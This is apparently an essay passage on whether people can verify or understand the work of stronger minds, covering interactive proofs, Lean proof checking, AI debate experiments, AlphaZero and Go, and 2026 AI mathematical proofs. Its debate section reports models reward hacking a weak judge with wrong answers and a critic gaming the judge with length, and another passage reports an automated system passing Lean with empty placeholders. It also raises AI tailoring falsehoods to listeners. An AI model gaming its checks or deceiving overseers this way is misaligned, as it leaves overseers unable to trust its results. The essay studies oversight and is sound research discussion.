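Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google published a paper by its AI system in November 2026 that, if the proof is correct, improves on the best proven guarantee of how fast a factoring method can run, set in 1992. Rumours also spread that month of a much faster method at one of the AI companies, but nobody has published one. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* points out that even a method that counts as fast in theory could be too slow to use. If the work grew as the tenth power of the number's length in bits, factoring a typical 2,048-bit key would take about 41 million years at a billion billion operations a second. A fast factoring method would make people less dependent on whoever finds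 the factors, but the person with the pencil could still check them by multiplying, as easily as before.

### P, NP and a tour of Sweden

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows as the input gets longer. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) uses Sudoku and jigsaws as examples, since a finished puzzle is easy to check however long it took to solve. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether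 everything in NP is also in P is an open question, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

Checking that an answer works can be much easier than checking that it is the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a route that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003 through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the map data could confirm that it visited every place once and was 855,597 units long. Confirming that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. By June 2003, however, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. Someone who receives a plan from a machine could likewise ask for a limit on how much better any other plan could be, but finding that limit may be harder than finding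 the plan.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a very strong chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. To show that the checkmate is forced, the explanation must cover every reply the opponent might make. If there are three possible replies to each of eleven moves, it contains 177,147 lines of play, which a computer could check but a person couldn't. With thirty replies each time, it contains about 18 million billion. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding a method takes less intelligence than inventing it, but he thinks that even understanding it could require more than the cleverest person has. His argument would be decisive if checking an answer always meant reading a complete explanation of it.

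### Questioning a stronger prover

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study what a weak checker could learn by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover of unlimited ability tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. The checker can do only a modest amount of computation and doesn't trust the prover. The system must allow an honest prover to convince her of a true claim, and must keep the chance that any prover convinces her of a false one very small.

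Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof that two graphs are different. A graph here is a set of points, some joined by lines, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by supplying the new names. Showing that they differ seems to require ruling out every renaming, and there are about 2.4 billion billion of these for graphs with only twenty points.

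Suppose the first graph is a path that joins four points in a row, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The second is a star, in which point 1 is joined to each of the others. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the protocol one round at a time:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs. Say she gets the path.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the prover the result, perhaps 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
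3. The prover replies that it came from the path, or that it came from the star. Here no point has three lines, so a competent prover answers "path".
4. The checker compares the reply with her coin. If it is wrong, she rejects the claim that the graphs differ. If it is right, she starts again with a new toss and new names.

Anyone could play the prover with four points, but with thousands the prover may need abilities that the checker lacks entirely. The checker still only tosses coins, swaps names and compares answers.

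If the graphs differ in structure, each renamed copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover is always right. If they are the same graph under different names, a copy of the first looks the same as a copy of the second. The prover then has no information about the coin toss, so it is right half the time at best. Its chance of passing twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. More intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because the message it receives doesn't contain the result of the toss.

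The checker's secret coin is essential to this protocol. More generally, Rao explains that if a prover could predict all the checker's questions, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the checker would have an ordinary written proof to read. Without randomness, conversation therefore doesn't let the checker verify anything outside NP.

The checker ends up almost certain that the graphs differ but has no idea how, because each correct reply told her only the result of her own coin toss. Goldreich and colleagues went further and showed that, if secure encryption exists, a prover can convince a checker of any true statement of the NP kind without giving her any other information. For example, someone could prove to you that a huge Sudoku has a solution without helping you fill in a single square. So checking can require much less than understanding, and Yampolskiy's point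 about explanations doesn't apply to checking.

### What Shamir proved

According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, results from 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might not add much to written ones. But on 13 December 1989 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan gave interactive proofs for a large class of counting problems, and on 26 December Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE.

*IP* is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try each possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions like whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. So the checker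 could become almost certain that the queen sacrifice wins without going through the 18 million billion lines.

The December method, which Shamir extended, first turns the question into a claim about the total of an enormous sum. The checker can't add it up, so the prover sends her a polynomial that supposedly summarises the sum, and she tests it at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten numbers, so if she picks from a billion, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one there is at most ten in a billion. If they don't match, the prover has to defend another false claim about a shorter sum, and then another, until the claim is simple enough for her to calculate the answer herself.

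A polynomial-time checker can therefore use what Kol, Oshman and Saxena call a "powerful but untrusted prover" to settle any question in PSPACE. This is the best available reply to the idea that a large enough gap in ability leaves the weaker side helpless. The gap between prover and checker may be larger than the gap between any superintelligence and people, and the prover may try to deceive the checker, but it will almost always fail.

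A snail couldn't act as the checker because it can't follow a protocol. The checker needs a few general abilities, which people have. More intelligence than that makes no difference to whether she can be fooled on this kind of question. This fits Hanson's view that crossing a threshold is what matters.

The theorem has limits as well. It requires an honest prover that can solve the problem, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE it may be impossible to build one. It protects the checker from believing something false but can't make an unwilling prover answer. The question also has to be mathematically exact before the conversation starts.

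### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians already use a simpler kind of check: a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, that mechanically checks every step of a formally written proof. Each line must be an axiom, a definition or a consequence of earlier lines under a fixed list of rules. From "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", the program accepts "12 is even" because the three lines fit a permitted pattern, which doesn't depend on what "even" means. It checks a million-line proof the same way, and the result doesn't depend on the writer's reputation or intentions.

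The checker could contain a mistake, but people can guard against that by running several. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who states a theorem about *n* − 5 with negative numbers in mind may get a valid proof of a different theorem. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

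*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to put an AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the algebra that the argument needed. In one attempt, an automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. The other attempt produced a complete formal version, but only by listing the two deepest results as assumptions. The second version is honest and useful because readers can see its assumptions, but someone who knew only that "Lean accepted it" would misunderstand both.

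Checking a theorem's statement and definitions is much less work than checking its proof, because they are usually far shorter. It also takes much less insight than finding the proof did, but it does take some, and people can't hand all of it to the machine whose work they are checking. Park argues that this makes trained mathematicians more necessary. Any understanding of the proof also has to come from them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe a 166-page AI proof is correct but have so far learned very little from it.

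Park would like AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a program can check. He admits that a valid proof may still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. For many decisions, though, nobody can write the claim down exactly enough to attempt a proof.

### Advice that nobody can check

If a machine proposes a ten-year plan to shorten a hospital's waiting lists, the managers can check that the budget adds up and that the rotas cover every shift. They can't check how many nurses will resign in the sixth year, or whether patients will start coming in with complaints they used to ignore. By the time they know, they will have spent the money, and they will never see how the hospital would have done under a different plan. A trial on one ward would help, though mostly with effects that show up quickly.

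Moral advice is even harder to check. If a machine advises a woman to tell her dying parent a painful truth, she may know everything that happened afterwards and still not know whether the advice was right. People don't all accept any one procedure for settling such questions, let alone a quick one.

In these cases people judge an answer by how convincing it seems, and a wrong answer may be more convincing than the right one. Yampolskiy compares this with what adults tell small children about where babies come from. Adults may give a simplified explanation, a story about a stork, or an explanation so technical that it only sounds like an answer to the child. The stork story is easy to remember and satisfies many three-year-olds. Yampolskiy expects an advanced AI to be able to tailor falsehoods to its listeners in the same way, using knowledge of how people think.

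People have some experience of judging others more intelligent than themselves. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that people have the most influence over a group when they are somewhat brighter than its average member, partly because people find it hard to understand someone much brighter. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested the idea on managers in international companies and found that the managers' leadership ratings rose with intelligence up to a point and then fell.

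The raters judged how the managers led, and the study didn't measure whether the brightest managers made better decisions. It shows that people don't reliably rate the cleverest managers as the best leaders, but not that they reject good advice from very clever colleagues. The gap between a bright manager and a very bright one is also tiny compared with the gap in the snail analogy. A machine might not have the same problem, since it could present itself at whatever level of intelligence people rated highest. That would make it more popular, but people would be no better able to tell whether it was right.

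### Letting two machines argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally strong AI systems defend different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument, but the opposing system can point it out. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth when the opponent is as capable as the liar.

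The first large success came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. The debaters wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a program marked any quotation that appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

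| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to win the judge over. This made judges more accurate when the systems debated, but less accurate when a single system advised them. The second result is worrying because a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually has a single adviser.

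The debaters in this experiment were stronger mainly because they had the book. The judges could also use the marked quotations to verify one kind of claim. If a debater quoted a line in which the captain admits to sabotaging the ship, the judge knew that the line was in the book.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 judgments from people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

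So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across the debate and group conditions, when people reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but these judgments were only about a quarter of the total. The marked quotations probably contributed to the earlier 88%, but the result can't be attributed entirely to them because Khan's experiment also used different participants and questions.

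AI judges got mixed results from the same debates. One model improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro's team also had groups of models discuss their verdicts. When all the judges were copies of one model, those who started in the minority gave in more often if they were right than if they were wrong. In groups of different models, those who started in the minority gave in more often if they were wrong.

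Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess a stronger model's answers. The answers were to programming and logic problems, and the researchers hid no information from the judges. In some trials, a second copy of the stronger model criticised the answer. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked whether the criticism was correct. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when a critic was present. One judge had tested the answer itself in at least 67% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed from trials without a critic, compared with at most 31% from trials with one.

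Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic can tell a judge where to look, but the judge must still be able to see the mistake. If a program is faulty, the critic can name an input on which it fails. The critic of a ten-year hospital plan can name a worry about the sixth year, but the judge can't test that worry any more than she could test the plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help with such open-ended questions, but they did not try it on any.

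The debaters described so far had not learned from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. As training went on, the model got better at producing wrong answers that the judge would accept, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key.

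The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because length impressed the judge. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes properly. The researchers could detect the exploitation because they had the answer key. Without one, as with the hospital plan, they would have seen only that the judge seemed more and more satisfied.

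Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, who measured how often weaker AI systems successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in skill, debate worked best. In all four games, the overseers succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw became stronger.

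## What people have understood of chess, Go and mathematics done by machines

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Humans are the weaker thinkers in these cases, which makes the cases better evidence than animal comparisons about whether people can follow a stronger thinker. If people were to these machines as snails are to people, they couldn't see why a move was good even after the machine played it.

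In the second game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the machine built up an advantage and then shut off every chance of counterplay. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, recall that Kasparov was surprised enough to accuse IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. He would not have made the accusation if the moves had looked random to him. He understood the play well enough to doubt that a machine could have produced it.

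### What AlphaZero taught four champions

Deep Blue's programmers built human chess knowledge into it. AlphaZero, a later program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It arrived at many familiar ideas, though learning this way could have led it to ones that no person shares. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately read many human chess concepts from the activity of its network.

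Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the ideas that people did not have. AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search procedure then plays out many possible continuations. For any position, the researchers could compare the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it examined and rejected. As the network processes a position, its artificial neurons take on thousands of numerical values, which together form a vector, z. The researchers searched for another vector, v, such that

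v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ belongs to the chosen line and z⁻ to a rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the candidate concept, so the chosen line has to show it at least as strongly as the rejected line all the way along. The researchers favoured vectors with most entries at zero, on the principle that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

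Some of these vectors represented ideas people already had, and others fitted only a single position. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers first tested whether a machine could learn them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished version about positions showing that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games explained each concept better than patterns in human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

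Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of them, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
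| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle gives an idea of what the champions were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther, provoking Black into a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White could give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow this explanation, although one of the best players in the world had missed the plan.

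The improvement may not be entirely due to the concepts. The champions might have learned only to distrust the natural move, which would help with these puzzles whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues think world champions are less susceptible to this effect than weaker players, because they routinely look for unobvious moves. A comparison group could have tested that. The researchers used one when they taught the weaker programs, training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they don't describe one for the grandmasters. They call their result a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed.

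The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn. The researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so a concept that no weaker player could learn would have been dropped at the first stage. Most of the discarded 97.6% may have been familiar or trivial, but nobody examined them.

No one managed to say exactly what the concepts were, either. Schut and colleagues describe one as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces, and admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The grandmasters could explain particular moves and sometimes find similar ones in new positions, which is much more than a snail could do. But they were learning from examples without explanations, and it is hard to know whether they learned the machine's concept or a simpler one that often led to the same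 move.

### Go after move 37

Go players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*). Lee said the program's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he had to study Go more.

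Other professionals evidently felt the same. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the best move available. Each move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 51% chance when the best gave 54% scored 97.

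The quality of human Go play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, and then it rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 of a percentage point on average, a gain that accumulates over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60 of a game. Novel moves, the ones that first took a game away from every recorded sequence, improved even more. They had been about 0.6 of a point worse than other moves on average, and after AlphaGo they were only about 0.1 worse. Players also began making them earlier in the game.

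Go players could have improved partly by memorising the machine's moves, in which case better play would be poor evidence of understanding. To test this, Shin and colleagues discarded the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved too. Quality also rose in moves after the 20th, where players could hardly have memorised the right reply, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. It rose, too, in the moves players made just after an opponent had departed from the machine's preferred line. The researchers conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Players seem to have learned something general from the programs and applied it to positions they had never seen the programs play.

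A natural experiment makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. It also describes research by Choi and others, who found that move quality began to rise when a free program appeared in 2017 and levelled off within two years, about two percentage points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

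Go players learned from machines they had practically no hope of beating, but they stopped improving after closing only a small part of the gap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900 in Go. AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

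Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player in 2017, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo and concluded, as Gobet and Sala quote him, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". But Brinkmann and colleagues report that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, they found that professionals had increasingly chosen the moves it would choose. The agreement rose steeply once such programs became public, but it had already been growing for a long time without them.

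Beheim found something similar in the openings of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, which he analysed mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young Japanese professionals had caused a much greater upheaval in the 1930s, when they tried radically new openings, most of which later died out. Two moves are a coarse measure, and AI may have had more influence on later moves. Still, AlphaGo Zero, though far stronger than any human, plays a good part of the game as people already did, including most of its openings.

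### Proofs that people have taken in

A Go program gives a move and an estimated chance of winning, and the player has to work out the reason for the move. A proof does give reasons, but a reader can see that each line follows from the last and still have no idea why the theorem is true or what else the argument might be good for.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős conjecture whose Lean versions Park discusses. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five such pairs. In 1946 Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs there could be as the number of points grew. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit, using class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that people had developed for other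 purposes.

Nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day. They had checked, simplified and improved the argument, and put it in terms their colleagues could use. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Park uses the episode to distinguish a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. The machine supplied the proof, and other mathematicians could build on it because a few people had already spent years learning the number theory it relied on.

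In another of Park's examples, researchers worked out a machine's method as well as its result. They trained a small neural network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. When they took the network apart, they found that it represented numbers as positions on a circle and addition as rotation, using a mathematical tool called the Fourier transform that nobody had taught it. They could recognise the method because they knew Fourier transforms. Someone who didn't would have seen only a mass of numbers, and so might the researchers if the network had used mathematics that nobody had yet invented. People could still have come to understand the method, but only after inventing the mathematics themselves.

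By November 2026 experts had come to understand some machine proofs within weeks. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture early that month, using a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem concerns how much of its data a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

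Later in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns that need a power supply. Their algorithm finds one without relying on chance, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three had verified, simplified and clarified them. This is fairly strong evidence that they understood the algorithm, because it is very hard to simplify an argument without understanding it.

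More recently, on 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. They had long asked whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of it in place like this. The paper gives an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the company's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

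Anyone with the right training can read these five pages in an afternoon, so length is not the obstacle it was with the 166-page proof from which NPR's mathematicians learned so little. But reading them is not enough to find out whether the operator is an isolated oddity or an example of something mathematicians can use elsewhere. Most mathematicians already have good reason to believe the result, largely because other people and several programs have checked it.

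Even before AI, mathematicians faced proofs they couldn't fully check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Hales understood his own strategy. A proof can therefore be too hard for its readers to check fully without coming from a higher kind of mind.

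### What mathematicians want from a solution

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The medallists think that understanding takes time and develops through people's interactions with one another, and that AI companies' race to solve famous problems threatens it.

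Charter 97's *Математики против машин* (2026) reports the mathematicians' argument that famous problems guide research, because people who try to solve them usually have to develop new ideas and methods. Mathematicians spend months or years discussing partial results in seminars, looking for clearer arguments and connecting the results with older theories, which turns one person's breakthrough into common knowledge. If correct answers arrive faster than anyone can read and explain them, the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of how much people understand.

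People can learn from a problem they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by writing down the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and these differ by 6 each time. He went on to discover that repeatedly taking differences also leads to a constant for fourth powers, fifth powers and so on, and that the constant is always the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to the power. He did not prove the theorem, but he found a real pattern for himself, which he would have missed if someone had simply told him that the theorem was true.

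Other mathematicians had been saying similar things. Leiden University (2026) reported that Peter Scholze, who signed the statement, had already said in June that human understanding was the goal of mathematical research. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and describes the part of mathematics that machines now produce as the residue of mathematicians' work rather than its product. June Huh, another signatory, told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI’s ability*) that a major problem matters because solving it lets people ask the next question. He worried that if everyone writes papers and no one reads them, people could end up "producing more knowledge while understanding less".

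Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages written over decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks that interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take many mathematicians working together.

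The comparison is fair with regard to the size of the proof. But the community behind the classification formed as the proof was developed, so its members could question one another, as the Higgs physicists could. With a machine's proof, a community has to form afterwards, and people have to want to join it. Nine people did so for the Erdős problem, which was famous, but an obscure theorem may attract nobody.

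Both sides in this dispute assume that people can understand the machines' proofs. The medallists worry that nobody will have the time or incentive to do so, which would be a strange worry if the proofs were beyond human understanding. Their concern is closer to the practical problem of the trillion steps than to McGinn's cognitive closure. A lack of time or incentive might leave people just as ignorant as closure would, but universities, journals and AI companies could do something about it.

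### Games with fixed rules

Chess, Go and mathematics may be unusually easy cases for people to understand, because people invented both games and wrote the rules of proof. Some writers on superintelligence distinguish bounded domains, where the rules keep even superhuman performance more or less recognisable, from unbounded ones, where a stronger mind might find solutions unlike anything people have done.

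A chess program confined to the rules can only play better chess, but one that can also affect the software running the game might win by making a series of pointless-looking moves that trigger a bug. A grandmaster watching would learn nothing about chess. A programmer might still work out what had happened, so the unfamiliar solution isn't necessarily beyond explanation, but people would first have to realise that the program was exploiting the software.

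A solution's purpose can keep it intelligible even where rules don't. People have to be able to find their way around a city, so a machine's design for one would be bad if it made no sense to them. But a cure for ageing could consist of hundreds of small interventions that work together for no reason anyone can summarise, and patients would still be happy to take it.

Bounded domains also contain things that nobody understands. Computers have listed every possibility for chess positions with only a few pieces left and worked out perfect play. In some of these positions the winning side needs fifty moves or more, and experts often can't see what most of the moves are for. The computer found the moves by exhaustive search, so they don't show a superior mind at work. This may be one of the long computations that have no shortcut, even for a superintelligence, though someone may yet find a principle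 behind the moves, as people have for simpler endings.

The machines' lead in these fields is also hard to compare with the lead that people have over snails. AlphaGo Zero's advantage of nearly 1,300 rating points is enormous for Go, but it is a gap between two players of the same game, which a snail can't play at all. The 2026 proofs likewise rest on definitions and theories that people had developed, such as the theory of class field towers. These cases therefore count against the claim that people can't follow any mind stronger than their own. They are much weaker evidence about a mind whose work rested on centuries of discoveries it had made by itself.

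Even then, people might be able to catch up if somebody taught them. A person from the sixteenth century who knew about guns could probably learn how a nuclear weapon works from good textbooks over several years, but not from a day's visit to the factory. Lee Sedol had only move 37 itself to learn from, whereas the four champions had something like textbooks, because researchers could examine AlphaZero's network, choose the most teachable ideas and present them as puzzles.

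## Whether people can build an intelligence they do not understand

DeepMind's engineers built AlphaZero before anyone knew what four chess champions could learn from it. Some writers doubt that anyone could build a general intelligence this way. They argue that people must understand a mind to build it, and that no mind can fully understand another as complex as itself, let alone a stronger one. If they are right, humans can't build a superintelligence.

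According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, born in 1929. *Modern Adage* (O'Toole, 2016) traces the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who attributed it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938, when the engineer would have been about nine. Other writers credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but O'Toole found no examples of this from before 1980.

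### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith have worked out the argument in most detail, in a book subtitled *AI without fear*. They restate it and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). A computer runs algorithms, they argue, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Equations can model some systems well, but not a complex system, which exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently as its context and history change. A person living among other people is such a system. They conclude that mathematics can model human intelligence only partially, so no computer will reproduce it, however fast it runs.

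Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they have to answer the objection that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle. They reply that Deutsch's principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, is a conjecture. The simulation would also need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason to think nobody will copy a particular brain this way. They add that even an exact copy would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and couldn't forecast that world, but this is also true of a person.

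Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather. This comparison helps their opponents, because a forecast predicts tomorrow's rain better than a person looking at the sky, even though it leaves out almost everything that happens in the atmosphere. A partial model of human thought might also do better than people at much of what they care about. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to reproduce human thought at all.

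### Building without a theory

Natural selection produced human brains without understanding anything. Engineers understand much more, but they don't design today's AI models part by part either.

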